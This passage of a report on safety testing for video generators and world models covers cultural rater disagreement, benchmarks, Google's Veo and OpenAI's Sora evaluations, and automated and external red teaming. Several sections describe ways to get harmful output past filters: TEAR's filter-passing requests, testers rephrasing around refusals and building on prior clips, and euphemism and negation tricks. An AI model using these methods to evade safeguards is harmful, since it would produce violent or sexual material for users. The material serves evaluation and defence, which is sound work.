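To choose between these, developers need the raters' reasons as well as their scores. Suppose the clip in the example shows a hand gesture that means a death threat in group B's country. A sensible context rule would block the gesture when a user aims it at a real person and allow it elsewhere. Now suppose the clip shows dancing at a funeral, which group B finds undignified. The percentages could be identical, but allowing the clip would be better because nobody is in danger and funeral dances are a real custom in some countries. The DIVE raters left 5,372 written comments, and a company could read that many in a few days.

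Developers can also use milder measures than blocking content. Wan described a Google feature that blurs nude pictures in a phone's messages and lets the user decide whether to look. It is on by default for people under 18 and off for adults. She also told Convo AI World that when Google's labellers find samples that don't fit the written policy, they pass them to the policy team, which may change the wording.

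World models make two of the options harder to apply. A regional rule depends on where the user is, but a user can record a session and post it anywhere. A context rule has to hold for the whole session, because a user might start with a museum reconstruction of a massacre and be playing one of the killers after three text edits.

### Accuracy and harm in video

Research on culture in generated video has grown in 2026, but so far it has mainly examined whether the videos depict cultures correctly. *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three video models on scenes from ten countries, with questions about the people, their behaviour and the setting. The best model scored 56.8% overall, and none scored above 52.1% on behaviour, which includes greetings and other gestures. Panels of five residents in each of nine countries also ranked the videos. The model they ranked last had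 the highest score on a standard measure of video quality, which gives the same mark whether people greet each other with a namaste or a handshake. A developer that relies on general quality scores will therefore get no warning of cultural mistakes.

A video can depict a culture accurately and still do harm. One that shows villagers humiliating a lower-caste neighbour could be correct in every detail and be used to torment somebody, whereas showing a handshake in place of a namaste is inaccurate but hurts few people. *CultureVidBench* (2026), which covers 12 countries, left out harmful and offensive prompts. SafeGen-Bench includes them, but its hate and discrimination category avoids prompts that depend on subtle cues such as eye contact or facial expression, because current models don't handle these reliably. Neither benchmark therefore tests for offence that depends on a glance or on the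 way someone hands over an object.

### Whose norms should count

Even when ratings are good, people disagree about how much weight local norms deserve. One argument for respecting them is that a global rule also reflects some group's local norms. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuRSE-Bench*, a set of tests for image generators, that a label with no stated culture reflects the outlook of the annotators and test designers. If most of them live in California, the standard will mostly reflect Californian norms. IMDA likewise recommends that the threshold for harm match the expectations of the society concerned.

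Critics of this approach worry about who gets to state those expectations. Jang and colleagues' East Asian sources include a lexicon of coded political terms and memes for evading censorship in China, and lists of keywords that trigger censorship on platforms there. These are good evidence of what a phrase means to people who know the code. But a developer that used them as a blocklist would help the censors, because citizens use some of the codes to criticise their government.

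Majority opinion can be as problematic a standard for judging content as a government's views. When testers in the Singapore challenge asked a model in Malay about women who don't wear a headscarf, it answered that older women who don't are a bad influence on teenagers. The testers flagged this as religious bias, although most people in a survey might have agreed with the answer. Indonesian participants said that such views were less common in their country, except in the province of Aceh. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect dominant norms in each country and may underrepresent minorities, migrants and Indigenous communities.

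Part of this dispute comes from confusing what a scene means in a given place with whether that meaning justifies a restriction. The meaning is a question of fact, and local people are the best judges of it. The restriction is a question of values, which a local majority can't settle on behalf of a minority it dislikes. A developer could rely on regional reviewers to explain what a scene means, then apply the same standard everywhere to decide whether to restrict it. For instance, the standard could restrict content that attacks people for who they are or puts someone in danger, but not content that merely embarrasses the powerful.

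That standard isn't neutral either, because it ranks harm to individuals above insult to the sacred, and many believers would reject that ranking. No procedure for collecting ratings can remove this disagreement. But the developer can publish which of its regional rules come from reviewers and which from a legal order, so that users know whether a restriction reflects local attitudes or a government demand.

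### When reviewers don't know what they are looking at

Some apparent grey areas are gaps in reviewers' knowledge. Suppose ten reviewers watch a video of a football crowd, and one flags it after recognising the number on a banner as a neo-Nazi code. The other nine call the video harmless because they don't know the code is there. Only 10% of reviewers have flagged the video, so the disagreement looks like a mild difference of taste.

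Jang and colleagues' benchmark has 10,709 prompts for everyday scenes that carry a hostile or offensive meaning in one of six regions. The researchers removed any symbol whose meaning was in dispute. They had AI judges rate descriptions of the scenes for harm from 0 to 10. Judges with background knowledge of the relevant region gave an average rating of 7.74, compared with 6.92 for a judge with none. The difference disappeared on 2,648 other prompts whose harm was obvious anywhere.

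Relevant cultural knowledge made the judges stricter, rather than the instruction to think about culture. When the researchers gave the East Asian judge notes on Europe instead of East Asia, its average score fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it gave with no notes. The judges were AI models, so their scores don't measure how many human reviewers would miss the same scenes, though native speakers did confirm that the prompts were harmful in their region. The experiment may also understate the problem, because every judge knew which type of harm to look for, and a reviewer at a company usually wouldn't.

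A developer can separate the two cases by explaining the code to the nine reviewers and asking them to rate the clip again. If most of them change their minds, they had missed a real harm, which was an unforeseen risk if the company had no rule or test for it. If they understand the code and still disagree, the clip belongs in the grey area.

Letting reviewers say they don't know also helps. The DIVE raters could answer "unsure" and give a lack of cultural context as the reason. A developer that counts such answers as "not harmful" loses a useful warning. But the option only works for people who suspect they are missing something, and most of the nine reviewers who passed the football clip would have had no reason to. Without the tenth reviewer, the clip would have passed unanimously, and no measure of disagreement would have flagged it.

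Many of these harms are nevertheless foreseeable, but developers have not examined them. Jang and colleagues traced every item to at least two independent sources, including databases of hate symbols, court cases and government reports.

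## Tests inside the company: forecasts, evaluations and automated search

Staff can find foreseeable harms with the least effort before the model is finished, by asking who might use it, how people might abuse it and whom it could hurt. Once the model works, they can measure the harms they predicted and then search for others, by hand or with a program. Companies do most of this in private, but they and outside researchers have published enough to show how the methods work and what they tend to miss.

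### Imagining harms in advance

People who build AI products often skip thinking about possible harms. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts for AI prototypes. Three of the four with some expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did.

The researchers then built Farsight, an add-on to the tool where a person writes the prompt. Farsight compares the prompt with reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and displays the most similar news stories. A language model then suggests possible uses of the product, the people each use would affect, and the harms those people might suffer. The person writing the prompt can edit these suggestions or add new ones.

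Starting with a model's likely uses and the people they affect helps a team consider people who never use the product. Suppose a team is building a world model that turns a photograph into a place users can walk around. One likely use is revisiting a childhood home. This affects the family that lives there now, since a stranger with a photograph of their front door could explore a convincing, partly invented version of their house. A team that started from a list of forbidden images would probably miss this risk.

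Wang and colleagues studied 42 people who build AI prototypes and found that they became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. Participants also found Farsight more useful than existing resources, and said it made them think about end users and about harms that are less immediate. This is good evidence that prompting people to consider harms helps them produce a better list. But the study covered products built on language models, and it didn't test whether the listed harms later occurred.

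Other tools rely more on past failures. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares new products with 2,034 recorded incidents. It describes each product and incident by eight features, such as the technology, the setting and the type of output, and ranks incidents by how well these features and the written descriptions match. An AI judge preferred its recommendations to those of a generic system in 86.2% of comparisons.

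But when 21 people tried RiskLens, they raised considerations that the eight features left out. The researchers added 13 more, including existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups a product might affect. The original list covered who uses a product but not who else is at risk from it.

A forecasting method can also rule out new answers by design. In *ECHO* (2025), crowd workers and a language model read short scenarios and choose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. The method then keeps the harms that at least half of them chose, or the most popular ones if there is no clear majority. This makes the answers easy to compare, but participants can't add a harm that isn't on the list. Majority voting would also discard a harm that only one person noticed, which may be the most valuable answer in a search for unforeseen risks.

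### How Google tested Veo 3

Google's *Veo*, a technical report on the Veo 3 video model, describes in unusual detail what happens after the forecasts. Google considered both deliberate misuse and harm from innocent requests. For example, someone who asks for a video of a civil conflict may want a news-style scene but get extreme gore.

| Activity | Who carries it out | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development evaluations | The model's builders | Quick feedback while they improve the model |
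| Assurance evaluations | A separate team | Independent evidence for the release decision |
| Red teaming | Specialist staff and recruited participants | New failures and ways of attacking the model |
| Council review | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | A decision based on all the results |

During development, an automatic classifier checks videos against Google's policies. It assesses the text and video together, because a harmless caption about a pig becomes an insult when paired with footage of a person from a marginalised group.

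The assurance team doesn't show its test prompts to the builders, who might otherwise adjust the model until it handled those prompts well but still failed on similar ones. The team does share its general findings so that the builders can fix problems. But the prompts still follow Google's policies and known risk areas, so a secret test can miss the same risks as a public one.

Google used a fixed test and an open-ended one to look for bias in Veo 3. In the fixed test, the model generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, and testers recorded the apparent skin tone, age and gender of the people shown. The model tended towards lighter skin when the prompt did not specify race. In the open-ended test, the testers looked for "unexpected model behaviour" in a small number of videos. They found that certain terms made people from particular groups appear for no good reason, a link that counting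 skin tones across professions would not have revealed.

Red teamers worked throughout development and looked specifically for new failures. Google then used their findings to decide which areas the evaluations should cover. The report doesn't give the number of new failures or describe them, so outsiders can't judge how productive the search was.

Google also found little evidence that Veo 3 could assist with cyberattacks or weapons. It based this conclusion partly on weaknesses that a later version may not have, such as poor rendering of text and frequent cuts between dramatic camera angles.

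The company's model cards are much shorter. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) summarises the same four activities and reports the main findings, including that Veo 3 could make deepfakes, though worse ones than dedicated tools. The *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (April 2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the method and reports no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1. That comparison is useful for harms the tests cover, but it can't reveal a problem that both models share and no test measures.

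The 19 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) covers a model that creates and edits video from text, pictures, sound and other video. The card adds automated red teaming to the list of tests and says the human red teamers came from outside the development team. Unlike the Veo 3 card, it doesn't mention assurance evaluations or report any safety findings. Google may still run assurance evaluations, since the card describes its list of tests as incomplete, but readers get less safety information than they did for Veo 3, even though the model accepts more kinds of input.

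The Omni card also reports that Google has restricted the model's ability to change what people in a video say while the company studies how to offer this safely. The restriction will prevent some harms that no test has found, as OpenAI's limits on uploads did for Sora 2.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists an August update to the Omni Flash card and a card for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash dated 5 November 2026. It has no entry for any Genie world model.

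### What the Sora 2 numbers measure

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) includes safety figures. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts through red teaming, sorted them by policy area, and ran them through a version of the model meant to fulfil every request. OpenAI then graded the results and turned them into an automated test of the filters that check video frames, captions and speech.

The test has two measures:

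unsafe content stopped = unsafe items blocked ÷ all unsafe items

harmless content allowed = harmless items let through ÷ all harmless items

OpenAI calls these "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse". Both are needed because a filter that blocked every video would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

| Category | Unsafe content stopped | Harmless content allowed | Unsafe items missed per 1,000 |
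|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 |

The filters stopped most of the prohibited content in the test. OpenAI seems to have treated self-harm more strictly than other subjects. In that category, the filters missed only 3 in 1,000 unsafe items but blocked 54 in 1,000 harmless ones, the highest false-alarm rate in the table.

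In practice, the filters' results depend on how often people ask for prohibited content. Suppose users make a million requests and 1% of them would produce prohibited violence. At the rates in the table, the filters would miss 490 of those 10,000 videos and block about 29,700 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of all blocked videos would be unsafe. Real results will differ, partly because the test prompts came from people who were trying to cause trouble.

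The figures are also per attempt. If attempts were independent, a user with a 4.9% chance of success on each would have a 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one prompt will usually stop a near copy of it. But a determined user also learns from each failure, so a low miss rate per attempt gives only limited protection against them.

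Small differences between the categories may mean very little. OpenAI doesn't say how many items each category contains. If each had 500 unsafe items, the gap between 95.10% for violence and 96.82% for extremism could easily be due to chance.

The table also has no row for misleading videos, although OpenAI had named them as one of Sora 2's new risks. The political persuasion row covers only part of that problem, and the use of someone's likeness without consent appears only in connection with sexual content. OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. The published figures therefore cover the harms that are easiest to score, and a high average across the six rows is not evidence about the others.

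### Letting a program search

Developers can also automate red teaming. Parker Barnes, a product manager who works on the safety of Gemini and Veo, said in The Prodcast's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI* that Google does this before launching its models. Some inputs imitate those of attackers, and others imitate those of well-meaning ordinary users. Ferreira, a technical lead on Gemini safety, added that "you really cannot predict all possible failure modes", so the company also monitors its models after release.

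The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Propose a prompt, usually by asking a language model to rewrite an earlier one.
2. Generate the image or video.
3. Ask another AI model to score the result for harm.
4. Keep the result if it is both harmful and different from those already kept.
5. Use the scores to choose the next prompt, and repeat until the time or money runs out.

Step 4 can be written as a rule. Keep a result v if

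h(v) ≥ t and d(v) ≥ m,

where h(v) is its harm score, d(v) is its distance from the most similar result already kept, and t and m are thresholds that the developer sets. Without the second condition, a program that discovered one way to get a bloody scene might produce thousands of versions of it and report each as a success.

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to the temporal risks described earlier, where harm comes from the order of events. The researchers trained a language model to write requests that pass text filters but lead to harmful videos. A second model then examines each video and revises the request over several rounds.

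The researchers started with 390 harmful requests, 65 in each of six categories. TEAR obtained a harmful video for 82.3% of them on Hunyuan-Video and 80.5% on Wan 2.2, both openly available models. FLIRT, the best older method, was designed for images and reached 57.2% and 56.4%. Ordinary prompts produced harmful videos less than 3% of the time. On the commercial models Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Ray 2, TEAR succeeded at least 85% of the time in most categories, though less often for pornography.

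Prompts that TEAR developed on one model also worked on another 76.4% of the time on average. When researchers report a weakness in one company's model, other developers therefore have good reason to check their own models for it.

It is less clear how many different harms the search found. He and colleagues measured variety by comparing the prompts, and found that they differed considerably in wording and meaning. But two prompts with no words in common can produce nearly identical videos of a stabbing, so a developer also has to compare the videos to tell how many distinct problems a search has found.

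### How much depends on the judge

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes ADVPIE, a program that searches for harmful images produced by innocent-looking prompts. It needs no special training. It records which prompts led to the most harmful images, compares its two latest attempts, and favours words that have worked before. The researchers reduce a successful word's advantage when it recurs, to limit repetition.

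The researchers began with 30 safe prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm and refined each prompt over 20 rounds. An attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool accepted the prompt and a separate judge rated an image harmful. The researchers used three automated judges and asked three trained people to assess a sample of 220 prompts and images per method for each model. For the image model FLUX, the judgments varied greatly.

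| Judge of ADVPIE's results on FLUX | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, a general AI model | 58.7% |
| LLaVA Guard, a safety model | 49.6% |
| Google's SafeSearch filter | 1.2% |
| At least one of three people | 37.0% |
| At least two of three people | 11.0% |
| All three people | 2.0% |

Differences in how the images were judged explain part of the gap. SafeSearch mainly looks for sexual and violent content and is cautious about flagging it. The human judges also had to agree that the prompt looked innocent, though some of the paper's own examples openly mention gore. Gemma 3 also supplied the feedback during the search, so the program may have learned to produce images that Gemma rates as harmful, whether or not people would.

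The ranking of methods is more reliable than the rates. ADVPIE did better than the three older methods on all four models when judged by a majority of people, including on FLUX, where the next best method reached 5.5%. It also came first in nearly every comparison scored by automated judges. A developer can therefore use an AI judge to choose between search programs, but shouldn't treat its count as the number of harmful images. Here, Gemma's count would have been about five times what a majority of people supported.

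Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see which mattered most. In tests for sexual content from a model with safety training, the full program's success rate, as judged by Gemma, was 37.7%. Without the scores that guide the program towards earlier successes, the rate fell to 21.8%, below the 27.3% it achieved with no feedback at all. Returning to what worked before makes a search efficient, but probably also keeps it close to harms it has already found.

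### Harms the judge was not told about

A scoring model flags only what its instructions and training lead it to recognise. In TEAR, the AI model GPT-4o judged the videos using detailed criteria, and the search covered violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. "Disturbing content" is broad enough to include some unforeseen risks, but the other five categories are familiar from content policies.

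In the world-model chase, a user keeps steering towards a frightened pedestrian. If the judge checks for blood, weapons and nudity, it will give the scene a low score. The program then discards the scene because h(v) is below the threshold, even if the scene is unlike everything else. The program also uses the low score to choose what to try next, which moves the search away from the harm. Running the program for longer mostly yields more examples of harms that the developer has already named.

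Automated search can still find unexpected routes to a known harm. TEAR, for example, found harmless-looking requests that produced violent videos. That may be the most useful result for a developer with good rules but weak filters, but it is only weak evidence that the rules cover everything they should.

One partial remedy is to ask the judge a broader question, such as whether anyone might reasonably object to the video. This would catch more unfamiliar problems but also flag many harmless videos, which people would have to review. The judge would still miss problems it can't interpret. Jiang and colleagues' AI judges missed some harm that came from sound and picture together, and a broader question might not have helped them detect it.

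### Grouping first and naming afterwards

Another approach is to generate many videos, group similar ones together, and decide what is wrong with each group only after looking at it. Yan Pang and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024). They took prompts from the forum 4chan and the image site Lexica and used three openly available models to make 5,607 videos. They then removed duplicates and failed generations, grouped the remaining 2,112 videos by similarity, and looked for common themes.

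The researchers ended up with five categories: distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political. They then asked 403 people to label the videos and used the answers to identify 937 as unsafe. Anyone would have thought to include pornography and violence, but few policies would have had a category for distorted or weird videos. Some videos may have fallen into that category because models drew bodies badly in 2024, so it might look quite different with current models.

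Pang's method produced harmful videos only 29.0% of the time on Hunyuan-Video and 31.0% on Wan 2.2 when He and colleagues later used it as one of the baselines for TEAR. That comparison measures how well a method produces harms from six existing categories, not how well grouping reveals new ones.

Grouping has limits too. Pang and colleagues started with prompts from places where people were already sharing unsafe material, so their groups could not include harms that arise only from innocent use. Rare harms are also easy to miss. If one video in 2,000 shows a particular problem, a set of 2,112 will contain about one example, which is too few to form a group. The groups also depend on what the program compares. If it compares only pictures, it may group a terrifying chase with children playing tag.

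Tang and colleagues followed a similar order in designing RiskLens, but used written descriptions instead of videos. They let a language model label products and incidents freely, merged the labels into 127 capabilities, and then settled on eight features. Users still found gaps, so the researchers added 13 more features. Deriving categories from the material avoids some of the designers' assumptions, but the categories can't reflect information that the material leaves out.

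A developer could combine grouping with automated search by having the program look for variety and ignore the harm score at first. Suppose it generates 100,000 eight-second clips and sorts them into 500 groups of equal size. Watching them all would take about 222 hours, while watching five from each group would take less than six. But if 2 of the 200 clips in a group are harmful, a reviewer who watches five at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing either. It would make sense to watch more clips from groups that mix very different scenes, and every clip that fits no group.

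To test a world model, the program would have to vary the user's actions and text edits as well as the opening prompt, and reviewers would have to watch whole sessions. At one minute each, the same sample of 2,500 would take about 42 hours to watch, roughly a week's work for one person.

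## Red teaming by outsiders

In-house tests and automated searches mostly find what a company's staff thought to look for, so developers also invite outsiders to attack a model before release. Outsiders may know things the staff don't, such as how rumours spread before an election in Kenya or which details make a fake medical video convincing. The regional reviewers described earlier have similar knowledge, but they rate clips that someone else has picked, while red teamers search for problems themselves.

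### The steps of a campaign

OpenAI has used external red teamers since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a campaign, from choosing testers to reusing what they find.

Staff begin by choosing areas to test, based on early evaluation results, known policy problems and the ways they expect people to use the model. Ideally, they ask of each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a video model that can animate a photograph, one answer might be harassment of the person in the picture by a former partner. The company would then know to recruit somebody who has worked with victims of stalking. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized areas such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it looked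 more for experience with misinformation and bias in pictures.

A weakness of this first step is that insiders draw up the list. If nobody at the company thinks of stalking, nobody recruits an expert on it. Ahmad and colleagues want testers to help shape the questions and broaden the areas covered, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since those testers were recruited to fit the original list.

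The company then decides which version of the model the testers will see.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can produce at all | Later changes may make the findings obsolete |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the refusals trained into the model work | The public will get something different |
| Before release, with safeguards in both model and product | Whether the surrounding filters work too | Enforcement against repeat offenders may be missing |
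| The released product | How everything works together | The public already has access |

A version of the model without safeguards is better for finding unforeseen risks, because a filter that blocks a whole subject also hides what the model would do with it. But some problems come from features of the product built around the model, such as a tool for combining two clips, and testers can find these problems only in a later version. A company that can afford to test both versions should therefore do so.

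In exploratory work, Ahmad and colleagues often let testers try whatever they like. In more structured work, they specify the subjects, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format of the results. The interface also affects how testers work. People who use the consumer product tend to behave like customers, while those with direct access through code can run hundreds of variations.

Testers usually record each finding as a prompt and its output, with a category, a severity rating and a note explaining the rating. This format works for a single picture, but Ahmad and colleagues expect it to need changes as interactions become more complex. For a world model, a useful record would need the starting image, every key press and text edit with its timing, the random noise the model started from, and any instructions that a second model added. Without these, the company can watch a recording of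 the harmful session but can't rerun the session to check whether a fix works. The category field also needs thought, because a new kind of harm may not fit any existing category.

After the campaign, staff work out which findings existing policies cover. For the rest, they have to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. For example, red teamers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices.

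In the last step, developers use the red teamers' findings to build a larger automated test. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red teamers' own. An automated check then measured whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E 3 refused or adequately rewrote the bad ones. OpenAI can rerun such a test with little effort on every new version. However, the added prompts only test ideas the red teamers already had, so they can't replace another campaign when the model gains a new ability.

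### The first Sora

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes outside red teaming of the company's first public video model, which made clips of up to 20 seconds. In early 2024, red teamers tried a version without the safeguards planned for the product. The main round ran from September into December, when the model launched, and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards during that time. Testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI thanks 20 of them by name, along with the data company Scale AI.

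If each were the maximum length, 15,000 clips would total about 83 hours of footage, which one person could watch in two working weeks. That is a substantial test, though small compared with the 500,000 requests OpenAI saw from artists with early access.

The testers covered sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation. They found that medical, science fiction or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and that metaphors and suggestive wording could get past some filters. They also uploaded photographs and videos, including some of public figures, tried different combinations of Sora's editing tools, and found that users could turn a harmless upload into erotic or violent material or a deepfake.

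Over many attempts, testers learned which words triggered a refusal and rephrased their requests. They then used the most worrying clip they had obtained as the starting point for the next, and eventually reached prohibited content that no single prompt would produce. A filter that checks each request separately is poorly suited to stopping this, because each step adds only a little. The technique matters especially for interactive models such as world models, which build on the previous result in normal use.

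OpenAI responded by adjusting its prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and classifier thresholds, and adding safeguards against the medical and fantasy prompts. It also applied stricter moderation to uploads that show people, and limited these uploads to some users at launch. It used some of the red teamers' prompts in its evaluations. In one of these evaluations, the finished system stopped 97.59% of about 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content, so about five got through. The test for deceptive election videos used around 500 synthetic prompts instead, so its results depend on how well a language model can imitate a human propagandist.

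OpenAI writes that the testers explored novel risks, but every finding it describes is a new route to a harm already on its list. The testers may have found no new kinds of harm, or OpenAI may have left them out. The Sora campaign is good evidence that outsiders find holes in a video model's filters. GPT-4o's voice imitation is better evidence that they can also discover a harm nobody had planned for, and it is relevant to video models now that they generate speech.

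### What later developers disclosed

Ten months later, OpenAI published much less about the red teaming of Sora 2. In the introduction to the Sora 2 card, OpenAI credits only internal red teamers with identifying new challenges. It mentions external testers later in the card and describes them as members of its Red Team Network, a pool of outside experts. It doesn't give their number, their countries or the dates of testing, or describe any of their findings, so readers can't tell whether the campaign was larger or smaller than the first one. Most of the content testing followed categories in OpenAI's usage policies, although the company also asked for feedback on emerging risks.

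Google's model cards changed in a similar way. The *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025), published in April, lists evaluations by "independent external groups of domain experts" alongside red teaming and the company's own tests. The Veo 3 card, published six weeks later, does not list external evaluations.

This doesn't prove that outside testing stopped. According to the Veo 2 card, internal specialists and recruited participants did the red teaming, whereas for Veo 3 Google DeepMind credits "specialist internal and external teams". It may have merged outside testing with red teaming. Still, the two can serve different purposes, since red teamers collect individual weaknesses, while an independent group of experts could give an opinion on the whole model. Neither card names the outsiders or separates their findings from Google's own.

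Google reports outside testing more prominently for its general models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external safety testing and further sections on outside tests for three dangers: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each section takes up about a page of the report, which is more than 90 pages long. For Genie 4, by comparison, Google has described internal evaluations and trusted testers.

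The difference probably reflects which risks companies have promised to assess. Their safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, and governments have set up institutes that can test for some of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the American and British institutes' pre-release tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as examples of unusually deep access. Most of this work doesn't cover a world model that lets someone rehearse stalking a neighbour. The first Sora card was also more open about who did the outside testing than Google DeepMind often is. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the company often mentions third-party assessment without naming the people or organisations involved.

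### An open crowd

A company can also open red teaming to the public. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. It ran from July to October 2023 and used DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. The results apply only partly to testing video models before release, because the competition used still-image models that were already public.

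A participant typed a prompt, received up to 12 images from different models and could submit a harmful one with an explanation. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted at least one image, for a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. Five professional safety raters from a pool of 14 then judged each pair.

Participation was very uneven, although the invitation was open. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied about 37% of all submissions. The organisers estimate from website visits that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

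The participants found ways to trigger failures that the organisers' categories had missed. Some prompts exploited the models' poor handling of negation. For example, "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" produced a bloody picture. Others relied on cultural knowledge, such as phrases with a hidden meaning or scenes that break a religious rule. Participants also showed that the models depicted African and Asian landmarks less well than Western ones. The organisers' categories already included a better-known trick, asking for ketchup or red paint to get something that looks like blood, and OpenAI's red teamers had found a similar one in DALL-E 2.

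Automatic filters performed poorly on these submissions. In 657 cases, both the text classifiers and most raters judged the prompt safe, but most raters judged 64.1% of the resulting images unsafe. Checking only the prompts would have let all of those unsafe images through. Image classifiers did better but missed about one in seven of the images that most raters judged unsafe.

The participants and the professionals disagreed most about stereotypes.

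| Type of harm | Submissions participants put in this category | Submissions at least three of five raters put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The two columns may not count the same images, but the gap for stereotypes is too large to be a labelling accident. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and admit that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the crowd. Some of the crowd's reports may also have been weak. Either way, a company that kept only the findings most raters confirmed would have discarded nearly everything the crowd reported about bias.

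The scoring made this worse because a submission earned 0.2 points for each of the five raters who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe. An image that offended one community and puzzled everyone else would earn little. Organizers who want to find disputed harms could instead give credit for clearly explaining who would object and why.

### The charge of security theatre

Some researchers doubt that red teaming deserves the trust that governments and companies place in it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicised exercises on language models, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what a company should publish afterwards. Only three of the six exercises had public examples of the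 harmful behaviour, and only one had a full public dataset, which contained 38,961 attacks.

Time limits also affected what the testers found. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to subjects where harmful answers came easily, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Two other exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

All six exercises turned up problems, but no company withheld its model as a result. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every concern "verges on security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

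The researchers found no cancelled releases, but they may have missed some because they looked for exercises that companies or journalists had publicised. A company that quietly dropped a model after a bad test would have little reason to write about it. Developers can also respond to a test without cancelling the release, as OpenAI did when it restricted uploads of people to Sora.

Feffer and colleagues concede that in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, acknowledges scepticism about red teaming but defends it as a way to imitate real attacks on a whole product, which tests of the model alone cannot do. The Sora campaign supports this, since several of its findings depended on uploads and editing tools.

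The criticism therefore applies less to the search for risks than to the claims companies base on it. Ahmad and colleagues largely agree, writing that red teaming is not a panacea and that it needs thresholds set by people outside the company and some form of accountability for the risks it reveals.

Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The first Sora card covers several of them, including who took part, when, and which subjects they tested. It omits the cost, the testers' instructions, the level of risk OpenAI would have accepted and the areas that nobody examined. The last omission matters most for unforeseen risks, because the next team could start with the untested areas if they were listed.

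### What independence requires

Inviting outsiders doesn't make a test independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies control the terms of outside evaluations, whether they agree to them or commission and pay for them.

The most basic terms of outside testing are access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that evaluators often get no more access to a model than a customer has, and that they rarely get it more than a few weeks before release. In three weeks of full-time work, one tester could play at most 7,200 one-minute sessions of a world model, even without stopping to take notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, so that a company can't restrict them once evaluators start following a worrying lead. It also warns that a company with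 too much control over the evaluators' notes can undermine the assessment.

Companies also choose which outsiders can test their models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps them get into its access programmes. Researchers from poorer countries are underrepresented, according to the work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). This is unfair, and it also weakens the search for unforeseen risks, which depends on testers noticing different things.

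Paid testers who hope for another contract have a reason to go easy on the company, but unpaid work excludes people who can't afford it. Red teamers may spend weeks looking at disturbing material, and Ahmad and colleagues call fair pay, mental health support and informed consent crucial. Early access can also give testers a head start in research or business. Paying testers a fixed fee regardless of their findings, through an intermediary that also picks them, would remove some of these pressures.

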